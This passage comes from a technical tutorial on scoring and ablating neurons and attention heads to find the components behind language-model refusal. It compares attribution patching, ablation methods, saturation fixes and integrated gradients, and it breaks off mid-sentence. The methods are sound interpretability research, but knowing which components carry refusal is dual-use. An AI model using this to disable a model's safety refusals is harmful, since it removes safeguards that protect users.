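Gradients can also shrink on every prompt separately, and then squaring or taking absolute values does not help. Mozer and Smolensky met this problem in a network that had learned a rule with fifteen regular cases and one exception. One hidden unit handled the rule and another the exception. With the usual squared error, the estimated relevance was 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit, although the rule unit was plainly more important. The slope of a squared error is proportional to the remaining error, so it was smaller on the regular cases, which the network had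 learned more precisely than the exception. With the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the error falls, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit.

The log-likelihood of a refusal has the same weakness. Its slope with respect to the logit of the correct token is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the model opens its refusal with a probability of 0.999, every gradient on that prompt has a factor of 0.001, so the prompts where the model is least certain dominate the ranking. A margin between two logits avoids this because its slope is 1 with respect to one logit and −1 with respect to the other.

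Syed and colleagues note that attribution patching fails completely when the metric is the KL divergence between the outputs of the intact and ablated models, because the gradient at the intact model is zero for every component. KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, so the intact model is at the minimum.

### Averaging over prompts

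A component has one score per prompt, and a ranking needs one score overall. Suppose there are two prompts and three components, with these estimated effects on the refusal margin:

| Component | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Q | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| R | −0.8 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.32 |

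The signed mean estimates how far removing the component would shift the average margin over these prompts. It is zero for P, because removing P strengthens one refusal and weakens the other by the same amount. The mean absolute value estimates how much the margin moves on a typical prompt in either direction, and it is the same for all three components. The mean square also ignores direction but gives more weight to large effects, so R ranks first.

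The signed mean is the natural choice for finding components that support refusal, since P does not do so consistently. For predicting whether pruning will disturb individual answers, P matters as much as Q, and the signed mean would hide it. However, random errors in the estimates cancel in a signed mean but accumulate when absolute values or squares are used, so a component with noisy scores can look important.

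Two papers use the name SNIP for scores that average differently. Lee and colleagues compute the gradient of the average loss over a batch and then take the absolute value, so gradients from different examples can cancel. Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example before averaging, a practice they credit to Michel and colleagues. The order may matter little before training, when the mean gradient is usually far from zero, but on a trained model such as Llama-2-7B-chat it can determine whether a weight's score is high or near zero.

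The order of squaring and averaging also affects the computation. When a program processes many prompts in one batch, it ordinarily returns weight gradients already summed over the batch, so the gradient for each prompt is lost. Keeping these gradients requires a separate backward pass for each prompt or special software. Activations avoid this problem because they have separate gradients for each prompt. Molchanov and colleagues compromised by squaring gradients averaged over a small batch, which still lets gradients from different examples in the batch cancel.

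### From weights to neurons and heads

Combining weights into a larger component raises a similar choice. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the values of g · w for the weights of one neuron. Molchanov and colleagues consider two ways to combine them:

square of the sum = (c₁ + c₂ + …)²

sum of squares = c₁² + c₂² + …

If a neuron has two weights with g · w values of +0.3 and −0.3, the square of the sum is 0 and the sum of squares is 0.18. If both values are +0.3, the results are 0.36 and 0.18. To first order, removing both weights changes the loss by the sum of their effects, so the square of the sum better reflects the effect of removing the whole neuron. Squaring a gate's gradient gives the same score, because the gradient is the sum of g · w over the weights that feed the gate.

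Even so, Molchanov and colleagues used the sum of squares when they scored weights directly, because the square of the sum had a very low correlation with measured importance for large groups. They attribute this to the vanishing gradient, since the sum is made of averages that training has pushed towards zero. Summing the weights' scores on each prompt before taking squares or absolute values across prompts avoids this problem. It lets opposing scores within a neuron cancel, as they should, without letting prompts cancel each other.

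The sum of squares also tends to grow with the number of weights. In a model with a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and heads of 128 dimensions, a neuron has 8,192 incoming and outgoing weights, while a head has about 2.1 million. If the two were ranked together, heads would have an advantage just because they have more weights.

Another error is to add the scores of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Zeroing either the incoming weights and bias or the outgoing weights is enough to silence the neuron. For a ReLU neuron, which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise, the scores in each set sum to activation × gradient, so adding both sets counts the neuron twice. For the smoother activation functions in most current language models, the two totals differ slightly, and only the outgoing total equals activation × gradient exactly.

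### Scores without a gradient

Weight magnitude is the simplest alternative. It needs no data and no backward pass, but it therefore gives the same ranking for every behaviour. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, a successor to Optimal Brain Damage, warns that pruning by magnitude often removes the wrong weights, because small weights can be necessary for low error.

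Wanda, a pruning score that Wei and colleagues tried alongside the gradient score, adds information from data:

score = |w| · ‖x‖

Here x lists the weight's input values over all tokens in a set of texts, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The formula estimates how much that one layer's output would change without the weight. Wei and colleagues counted only the tokens of the model's responses, so the scores for refusals differ from those for general text.

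A Wanda score does not depend on later layers. Two weights of 0.5 with inputs of size 10 both score 5, even if later layers turn the first weight's output into a refusal and the second's has no effect. A gradient score distinguishes them. Only the choice of text can link a Wanda score to refusal, so the contrast with general text matters even more for Wanda than for gradient scores. But Wanda needs only forward passes, which take much less memory than a backward pass through a large model.

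### The procedure

For refusal, the calculation looks like this:

1. Choose a metric, a set of harmful prompts, and a set of matched harmless prompts or general text. Keep some prompts aside for testing.
2. Choose the type of component and its reference value.
3. Run the model on a prompt and store the current value of each component. If the reference values come from a second prompt, run that as well.
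4. Run one backward pass from the metric to obtain the gradient at each component.
5. Multiply each gradient by the reference value minus the current value. Add the products within each component, which leaves one signed score per component for this prompt.
6. Repeat for all the prompts and take the signed mean, the mean absolute value or the mean square.
7. Score the same components on the comparison text, and apply a subtraction, set difference or penalty.
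8. Rank the components, ablate those at the top, and measure the behaviour on the prompts kept aside.

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*. They looked for the neurons that seven open-weight models rely on for legal questions, with mathematics, medicine, common sense and translation as comparisons. Their metric was the probability of the correct answer, and their score was activation × gradient with a reference value of zero. They chose this score over integrated gradients, which needs several passes per example because it averages the gradient over several points. They took the signed mean of the score over a training set, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero, and measured accuracy on separate questions.

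Removing the selected neurons made accuracy collapse in almost every case. On a Chinese legal test, Qwen3-8B fell from 64.5% to 0%, compared with 59.9% when the same number of random neurons were removed. But removing random neurons sometimes changed accuracy substantially too, although the paper describes this control as almost identical to the baseline. On a Swiss legal exam, it raised Qwen3-8B from 14.2% to 43.6% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 35.0% to 9.8%.

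The collapse may also have involved more than a loss of common sense. Five models that had scored above 70% on PIQA, the common-sense test, fell below 3%. PIQA offers two answers per question, so a model that had lost only its common sense would still score about 50% by guessing. These models had probably stopped giving usable answers.

The first ranking had no contrast step to exclude components that any fluent text needs. In both Qwen3 models, removing the neurons selected for one task also brought performance on nearly every other task close to zero. Onami and colleagues then used a set difference to drop the neurons that appeared on the lists for all seven tasks. For Qwen3-8B, this dropped 316 of 5,529 neurons. They report that suppressing the remaining neurons damaged only the task they were selected for.

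## Measuring the same thing by ablation

Onami and colleagues tested their ranking fairly, because their score and their ablation both used zero as the reference value. Other ablations replace the component with something other than zero, and their results can be very different. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution as choices that affect the outcome, and notes that researchers often leave them implicit. Anyone checking a score against an ablation must therefore first decide which ablation the score is supposed to predict.

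### What goes in the component's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the common ablation methods and adds a new one. Below, a(x) is the component's activation on prompt x.

| Ablation | What replaces a(x) |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | The average of a over a set of prompts |
| Resample | a(x′), where x′ is a random prompt from the set |
| Counterfactual (activation patching) | a(x′), where x′ is a matched prompt without the feature under study |
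| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average over the set |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its mean over reference prompts and its variation around that mean. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on every prompt, and later layers depend on that value. Setting it to zero may do a lot of damage, but replacing it with its mean changes nothing, because the activation carries no information about the prompt.

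Zeroing a component needs no data, and pruning does the same thing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) objects that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component.

The mean is usually less drastic, but it may be a value that the component never takes. A neuron that is at 0 on harmless prompts and at 4 on harmful ones has a mean of 2 over an equal mix of the two. Resampling avoids this by using the component's value on another prompt. However, that value carries information about the other prompt, and the result varies from draw to draw.

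Activation patching gives the most specific answer, because the two prompts can differ only in the feature of interest. Such prompts can be hard to find. Li and Janson point out that for text the method relies on pairs that share tokens at nearly every position, and that suitable pairs may not exist for more general behaviours. Refusal prompts are hard to match this closely, because prompts matched on subject, like Foo and Lee's, can still differ in wording. Patching can also mislead. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which patching a subspace of the activations changed behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway instead of the one that carried the feature.

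The direction of the patch also matters. Patching benign activations into the run on a harmful prompt tests whether refusal depends on the component there, while patching harmful activations into the benign run tests whether the component can cause refusal. The two scores can differ because the gradient comes from a different run in each case.

Optimal ablation replaces the component's output with a constant, found by gradient descent, that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a randomly drawn replacement is an average of the damage from individual constants, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest value.

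### States that never occurred in training

The main objection to zeroing is that training adjusted the later layers to the activations that earlier layers produce. Zeroing a component may put the network into a state unlike any it was in during training, and the output may then get worse for reasons that have little to do with the component's role.

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage that ablating a component can do. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or may conflict with the other components so badly that later activations become incoherent. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete the same information, because none of their replacements depends on the prompt, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation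 comes from spoofing.

They measured spoofing in GPT-2 small, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the median head or feed-forward block, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage from zeroing, 17.7% of the damage from resampling and 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation. By this reasoning, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

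The ablation methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson consider activation patching the best of the earlier measures where good prompt pairs exist, and this task has such pairs. The rank correlation with patching was 0.590 for zeroing, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

The argument for optimal ablation is weaker when every prompt calls for the same behaviour. For example, a neuron whose only effect is to trigger refusal might have an activation of 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. If the experimenter looks for the best constant on harmful prompts alone, that constant will be close to 2, the model will still refuse, and the neuron will seem useless. Mean ablation over the same prompts fails in the same way. Both methods need a reference set that also contains prompts the model answers.

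The distribution-shift objection is also much weaker when the purpose is to predict pruning damage. A pruned network runs with zeros in it, so the spoofing is part of the damage that its users will see. *Thinking Sparks!* defends zeroing on similar grounds, as a test of sensitivity to removing a head, and does not claim that it is the only correct way to estimate a mechanism's effect.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) kept zeroing for a more practical reason in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, a study of 54 small reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their results varied more between models with mean ablation, so they used zeros throughout. Lower variance makes results easier to compare but does not make them more accurate. Their selection method may also have favoured zeroing, because they chose the neurons with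 the highest average activation, and mean ablation leaves that average in place.

### Matching the score to the ablation

A score and an ablation are comparable only if they share a reference value. Take the neuron from the earlier examples, with a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 2.0 on a harmful prompt, and suppose its activation on a matched benign prompt is 1.8. The two predictions are

zero reference: 0.5 × (0 − 2.0) = −1.0

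benign reference: 0.5 × (1.8 − 2.0) = −0.1

Both predictions can be correct. The neuron supports refusal on the harmful prompt, but its activation is similar on both prompts. If patching in the benign value lowers the margin by 0.1, the second prediction is exact. Comparing that result with the first prediction would wrongly suggest that the gradient had overestimated the effect tenfold.

If the reference is a mean, the prediction depends on which prompts are used to compute it. If the neuron averages 0.2 on general text, the predicted effect is 0.5 × (0.2 − 2.0) = −0.9. If it averages 2.0 on harmful prompts, using that mean gives a predicted effect of zero.

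Averaged over a set of prompts, the scores for zeroing and for mean ablation differ by a simple term. Let ā and ḡ be the average activation and the average gradient over the set. Then

mean of a · g = ā · ḡ + Cov(a, g)

The score for zero ablation is minus the whole right-hand side, and the score for mean ablation is minus the covariance alone. They differ by the term ā · ḡ, which can be large. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares a mean-activation term with a covariance term for single latents. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few latents, each ideally standing for one feature.) Under zero ablation, the covariance term was larger in 52% of the estimates on GPT-2, 34% on Gemma-2-2B, 39% on Gemma-2-9B and 17% on Llama-3.1-8B. The GPT-2 and Llama figures come from only 46 and 23 estimates, respectively.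 Still, neither term was small enough to ignore, so a ranking made for one ablation may be a poor guide to the other.

Mean ablation and resampling have the same average first-order score, because the resampled values average to the mean. Their measured effects still differ in Li and Janson's figures, and a first-order score cannot predict that difference.

Optimal ablation does not combine well with gradients. Its usual metric is the distance between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's, which, like KL divergence, has a zero gradient at the intact model. A score for the refusal margin could use the optimal constant as its reference value, but finding that constant takes a separate optimisation for every component, which undermines the speed that was the reason for using a gradient.

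The ablation also has to be applied at the right point in the attention layer. The layer places its heads' outputs side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. To remove one head, the experimenter has to zero its output before that multiplication. Zeroing the same positions afterwards removes part of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the second version as a natural way to write the code, and compares the two on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. An experimenter who checked a correct score against the wrong version would probably conclude that the score was wrong.

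### The same analysis under several ablations

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, repeated one of their analyses under three ablations. They used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They then ablated the neurons for one task and measured accuracy on the others. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the average loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain, in percentage points, was as follows:

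| Domain | Activation patching | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Their conclusion that these neurons matter mainly for tasks in their own domain held under all three ablations. In all four domains, accuracy fell more within the domain than outside it. The sizes of the effects depended on the ablation. In physical reasoning, patching did about eight times as much damage as mean ablation. The largest effect was in formal reasoning under patching and mean ablation, but in language under zeroing.

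Han and colleagues attribute the larger effect of patching to the replacement values, which come from a version of the problem with a different answer and so push the model towards a wrong answer. The way the neurons were selected probably contributed too. Attribution patching picked them for their predicted effect under patching, so they were not necessarily the most important under the other two ablations.

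*Beyond Importance* (2026) reports a similar result for factual recall in GPT-2 small. Of 24 groups of components, the first layer's feed-forward block had the largest effect whether the experimenters replaced each group's activations with those from another prompt, with zeros or with their mean. The effect sizes again depended on the type of ablation.

Comparisons between scoring methods seem less stable across ablations. *Matryoshka attribution* tests how well various methods pick out a small set of components that can do a task with everything else ablated. Gradient-based methods that did well when the other components received activations from another prompt did much worse when those components were set to zero. Someone who chooses a score from a benchmark with only one type of ablation may therefore choose the wrong one if they plan to use another type.

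### How closely scores and ablations agree

The first large comparison used image classifiers. Molchanov and colleagues set filters to zero one at a time in three networks trained on ImageNet and measured the change in loss on a few thousand images. The rank correlation between this change and their first-order score was 0.965 for ResNet-101, 0.999 for VGG11-BN and 0.932 for DenseNet-201. Weight magnitude correlated less strongly with the change, at 0.587 for ResNet-101 and 0.300 for DenseNet-201.

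Some of this agreement came from differences between layers, which are easier to get right. Within single layers, the average rank correlation was 0.870 for ResNet-101 and 0.849 for DenseNet-201. These figures are more relevant to someone choosing among neurons in the same layer.

A separate experiment tested whether removing filters one at a time finds a good set to remove. It used LeNet3, a classifier whose first layer has only 16 filters, so Molchanov and colleagues could try every combination, including the 12,870 ways to choose eight. The greedy alternative removes the filter whose loss does the least harm, measures the remaining ones again, and repeats. For small numbers of filters, the exhaustive search was not significantly better. This supports using greedy search as the standard of comparison in larger networks, where trying every combination is impossible. It does not support ranking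 the filters once and deleting them from the lowest rank up, because greedy search measures again after every removal.

In 2023 Syed and colleagues found much weaker agreement in a small language model, an attention-only transformer that completes Python docstrings. They replaced the value passing along each edge with its value on a corrupted prompt. A straight line relating the effects from attribution patching to those from activation patching had a slope of 0.531 and an R² of 0.27, so it explained only about a quarter of the variance.

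Noise flattens a fitted line, which can explain the slope that Syed and colleagues took to mean that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio here was about 1.02. Overall, the estimates were therefore about as spread out as the measured effects, and the slope is no evidence of a general doubling. Some individual edges were clearly overestimated. When Syed and colleagues moved the value on one such edge gradually from clean to corrupted, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial gradient overestimated the effect of the full change.

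The two results look further apart than they are because one is a rank correlation and the other is an R². Squaring Molchanov and colleagues' ordinary correlations gives 0.86, 0.64 and 0.94 for the three networks, still far above 0.27. Part of the remaining gap may come from the size of the intervention. A filter in ResNet-101 is one of thousands, while an edge in a tiny transformer can account for a large share of the computation. The networks also respond differently to a change, since attention contains non-linear steps that the image classifiers lack. Neither experiment varied these factors separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

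Computing the score at the wrong point can produce a gap this large within a single network. In ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues' score for the first convolution in each block had a rank correlation of 0.955 with measured importance when the gate came after the batch normalisation layer, and 0.275 when it came before. Batch normalisation rescales every feature map to a standard spread. When the gate comes first, this rescaling probably undoes a slight weakening of the map almost completely, so the gradient at the gate is close to zero, but it cannot restore a map that the gate has removed.

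Newer figures are just as uneven. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It reports a correlation of 0.946 and a rank correlation of 0.972 for GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 and 0.097 for π0.5. Both models are recent transformers, and the method, robot tasks and altered instructions were the same, so high agreement in one model evidently doesn't remove the need to check the next.

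A weaker requirement is that the score predict the sign of the ablation's effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* made first-order predictions of the effects of ablating single latents. These had the correct sign far more often than predictions from probes, which are classifiers trained to read a feature from the activations. A probe can find a latent that correlates with a behaviour without affecting it, whereas a gradient depends on the path from the latent to the output.

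### A weak fit and a good circuit

According to the paper with the R² of 0.27, attribution patching also finds circuits better than ACDC, a slower search that patches edges and discards those whose effect on the metric falls below a threshold. This seems odd because attribution patching only roughly estimates the effects that ACDC measures directly.

The two results measure different things. To compare the methods, Syed and colleagues took three tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out a circuit by hand. They measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above all the others. Only the order counts for this, and only the order between the two groups. Suppose two of four edges belong to the circuit:

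| Edge | In the circuit | Measured effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| B | Yes | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| C | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| D | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The estimate for B is ten times too large, and the R² is almost zero. Yet both circuit edges rank above the other two, so the recovery is perfect. Something similar may have happened in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient, where only six edges outside the circuit had an absolute score above 0.25.

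The methods were also scored against circuits reconstructed by people, not against measured patching effects. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect and exist only for tasks someone already understands. ACDC could match the patching effects accurately and still score lower wherever those people had missed an edge. Its results also depend on the metric, and with KL divergence it did better than attribution patching on one of the three tasks. The comparison supports using attribution patching to find candidates, but not as a substitute for measuring their effects.

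### Dividing the work

Attention heads are few enough to ablate them all. For neurons, it is sensible to score all of them, ablate a shortlist of the highest-scoring ones, as Kramár and colleagues do, and then ablate a random sample of those with low scores. All three steps should use the same metric and reference value.

Syed and colleagues also recommend checking a shortlist. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept gave better results than attribution patching alone. The shortlist for neurons may have to be long. When Onami and colleagues suppressed increasing numbers of the top neurons, accuracy changed little up to about 100 neurons and fell clearly between 100 and 1,000. Ablating one neuron will therefore rarely have a visible effect on the refusal rate, so the ablations should record the refusal margin instead.

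Testing only the shortlist cannot find important components that the score missed. Wulff and Cangelosi, for instance, ran activation patching on layers that attribution patching had already picked out, so they would not have found an important layer with a score near zero. The random sample is used to check for such misses. If 300 low-scored neurons all have negligible effects, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the low-scored neurons are important. In a model with half a million neurons, however, 1% is still 5,000. The sample can show that a score regularly misses important neurons, but it will probably not find a handful of rare ones.

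Part of the sample should therefore be neurons that are more likely to have been missed, such as those just below the cut-off, or those with gradients close to zero but very different activations on harmful and benign prompts. Zhang and Wang's reliability score, which uses second derivatives, is another way to choose which estimates to check. Ablating a shortlist of 500 neurons and a sample of 300 on a hundred prompts each takes 80,000 forward passes, compared with about 50 million for ablating every neuron.

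## When the estimate for one component is wrong

Ablating a shortlist of high-scoring components shows which ones the score overestimated, but it misses important components with low scores. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrate on these false negatives. An estimate can be wrong because the metric is flat around the component's current value, because later layers respond non-linearly to the change, or because effects along different paths nearly cancel.

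### Saturation

A function saturates when it flattens out, so that changing its input barely changes its output. A common example is the sigmoid, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Suppose the metric is M = σ(a) and the component's activation is 6. Then M is 0.998 and the gradient is only 0.0025, so the estimated effect of setting the activation to zero is

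0.00247 × (−6) = −0.015

But σ(0) is 0.5, so the true change is −0.498, more than thirty times the estimate. Half of the metric depends on this component, yet its score would put it near the bottom of the list.

Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion hardly helps. The second derivative at 6 is −0.00245, so the extra term is ½ × (−0.00245) × 36 = −0.044, and the estimate becomes −0.059. Both derivatives are taken at 6, where the curve is nearly flat, but most of the change happens much closer to zero.

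Attention heads also contain a sigmoid. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token to produce attention scores, and a softmax turns these into weights that add up to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key varies, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. A head that gives 99.8% of its attention to one harmful word is on the flat part of that curve, near an input of 6. The query and key that direct its attention to that word therefore get sensitivity scores close to zero, although replacing either might halve the weight.

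Some functions are completely flat in places. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives the example F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 every derivative is zero, so a Taylor estimate of the effect of setting x to zero is also zero, however many terms it includes. The actual effect is to lower F from 1 to 0.

### Curvature in later layers

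Saturation is an extreme case of curvature. Milder curvature can make an estimate too large as well as too small. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an attention score, which is the product of a query and a key that both depend on the same residual stream. If the stream is a single number, X = 3, with a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, the attention score is 180, and setting X to zero removes all of it. But the score equals 20X², whose slope at X = 3 is 120, so the first-order estimate is a fall of 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true fall.

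In this case, adding the second-order term makes the estimate exact, because a quadratic function has no higher-order terms. The term is ½ × 40 × 3² = 180, which brings the predicted change from −360 to −180.

Normalisation is another source of curvature. Before each attention or feed-forward block, the network rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing one component changes the scale factor, and therefore the contribution of every other component. The error grows with the size of the change, which is one reason Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to work better for neurons and heads than for whole layers.

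### Cancellation between paths

A component can affect the metric directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that read its output. Suppose ablating a neuron lowers the refusal margin by 1.00 directly, but the resulting changes in later layers raise it by 0.90, so the true effect is −0.10. If the linear estimate is correct for the direct effect but 10% too high for the indirect effect, at 0.99, the neuron's score is −0.01, which is ten times too small.

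To look for such cases, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect. In the example this ratio is 10. For the three neurons in Pythia-12B that attribution patching had missed most badly and their repair had recovered, they found ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The two high ratios fit the explanation. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect paths.

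### AtP*

AtP*, the improved method that Kramár and colleagues propose, has a separate repair for saturated attention and for cancellation. For queries and keys, it computes the new attention weights exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the network:

score = (new attention weights − old attention weights) · ∂M/∂(attention weights)

To score a query, for example, the method takes the query from the contrasting prompt, combines it with the original keys, and applies the softmax. Suppose this lowers the attention weight on a harmful word from 0.998 to 0.5, and the gradient of the refusal margin with respect to that weight is 4. If the lost weight moves to a token that does not affect the margin, the repaired score is 4 × (−0.498) = −1.99. The ordinary score would be 4 × (−0.015) = −0.06. Repairing the scores for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

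The repair for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the network's L layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's contribution to zero, which blocks any indirect effect that passes through that layer. The final score is

1/(L − 1) × Σ |estimate with one layer dropped|

If the whole indirect effect of the neuron with an estimate of −0.01 passes through a single layer of a 32-layer model, dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of −1.00. Dropping the neuron's own layer leaves zero, and dropping any of the other 30 layers leaves −0.01. The absolute values add up to 1.30, and dividing by 31 gives a score of 0.042. This is less than half of the true size, 0.10, but about four times the original score, which may be enough to get the neuron onto a shortlist. GradDrop also raises the scores of components whose effects really do cancel, but ablating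 the shortlisted components will show which ones these are.

On a factual prompt in Pythia-12B, recomputing the attention weights removed most of the false negatives among attention components. Many of these were queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights considerably, as the saturation explanation predicts. GradDrop helped most with the neurons that attribution patching missed.

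GradDrop helps less over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt and averaging reduces it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For a set of prompts, they recommend only the attention repair for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons. A search for the components behind refusal normally averages over many prompts, so GradDrop's 32 extra backward passes per prompt in a 32-layer model are probably not worthwhile, even though reusing intermediate results can roughly halve them.

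### Averaging the gradient

Another way to deal with saturation is to measure the gradient at several points between the current value and the reference value. This method, integrated gradients, comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which applied it to a network's inputs. For a component it becomes

score = (v_ref − v₀) · average of ∂M/∂v between v₀ and v_ref

If only this component changes, multiplying its average gradient along the path to the ablated value by the size and sign of the change gives the exact ablation effect, because adding up a function's slope along a path gives the total change. In practice, the average has to be estimated from a few points. For a sigmoid whose input goes from 6 to 0, the gradients at 5, 3 and 1 are 0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966. Their average is 0.0828, and multiplying it by the change of −6 gives −0.497, very close to the true effect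 of −0.498.

The choice of points affects the estimate. These three are the midpoints of three equal steps from 6 to 0. The gradients at the start of each step (6, 4 and 2) would give −0.250, and those at the end (4, 2 and 0) would give −0.745. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how adding a vector to a model's activations changes refusal, uses midpoints for this reason. The error then falls with the square of the number of steps, with no extra computation.

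In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) use a version that needs less compute because it averages only the gradients on the original and contrasting prompts. They cite earlier work in which it did about as well when the two prompts differed only in small, specific ways. On the sigmoid, averaging the gradients at 6 and 0 gives an estimate of −0.757, which overestimates the effect by half but would still put the component near the top of the list.

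Moving one component at a time takes a lot of compute. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days for one task. Ablating each head takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt and measures the effect exactly. Integrated gradients computed separately for each component can therefore serve as a benchmark for other estimates, but they don't save time over ablation.

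*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) makes the method practical by blending the two prompts' inputs, which changes all components together, so the number of passes depends only on the number of steps. This version, EAP-IG, also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero at the original input but not at the blended ones. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because researchers often judge the resulting circuit by its KL divergence from the intact model. However, Zhang and Wang point out that EAP-IG no longer estimates the effect of changing one component alone, because each gradient comes from a network in which everything else has changed too.

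### Changing the backward pass

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs layer by layer. Like attribution patching, it needs little compute. The backward pass treats some parts of the calculation as constants, including the scale factor in normalisation and the attention weights.

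Treating part of an activation function as a constant can improve the estimate. For example, GELU outputs x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and rises with x. At x = 1 the output is 0.841 and the slope is 1.083, so the gradient predicts that setting x to zero will lower the output by 1.083. If Φ(x) is instead held constant at 0.841, the predicted fall is 0.841, which is exactly right.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared their scores with activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the task of naming the recipient, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. The correlation with activation patching improved most for the residual stream and the outputs of whole feed-forward blocks. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, it rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

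RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it ignores any effect a component has by changing where a later head attends. Edin and colleagues warn that this can discard crucial information. If refusal depends on an early component that directs attention to the harmful part of a request, RelP could miss that component.

GIM keeps the path through the attention weights but changes the derivative of the softmax. It is designed for cases such as a head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two attention scores shifts all the weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, which is correct for removing one score but misleading for removing both. GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This gives the third token some weight, so the gradients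 are no longer zero.

GIM also treats the normalisation factor as a constant and halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Halving corrects the estimated fall in the earlier example from 360 to 180, but only because the reference value there is zero. If X instead changes from 3 to 2.9, the attention score falls by 11.8. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 12.0, and the halved gradient gives 6.0.

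GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several components together, so we shouldn't expect it to predict the effect of ablating just one. Zhang and Wang measured its error on the five most important heads in each of 13 combinations of model and task, and it was less accurate than uncorrected attribution patching in 12 of them. Edin and colleagues report that GIM did best among the methods they compared on a benchmark that tests whole circuits.

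### Correcting for curvature

The most detailed study of these errors is the one Zhang and Wang published in June 2026. They start from the Taylor expansion and write the error of the first-order estimate as

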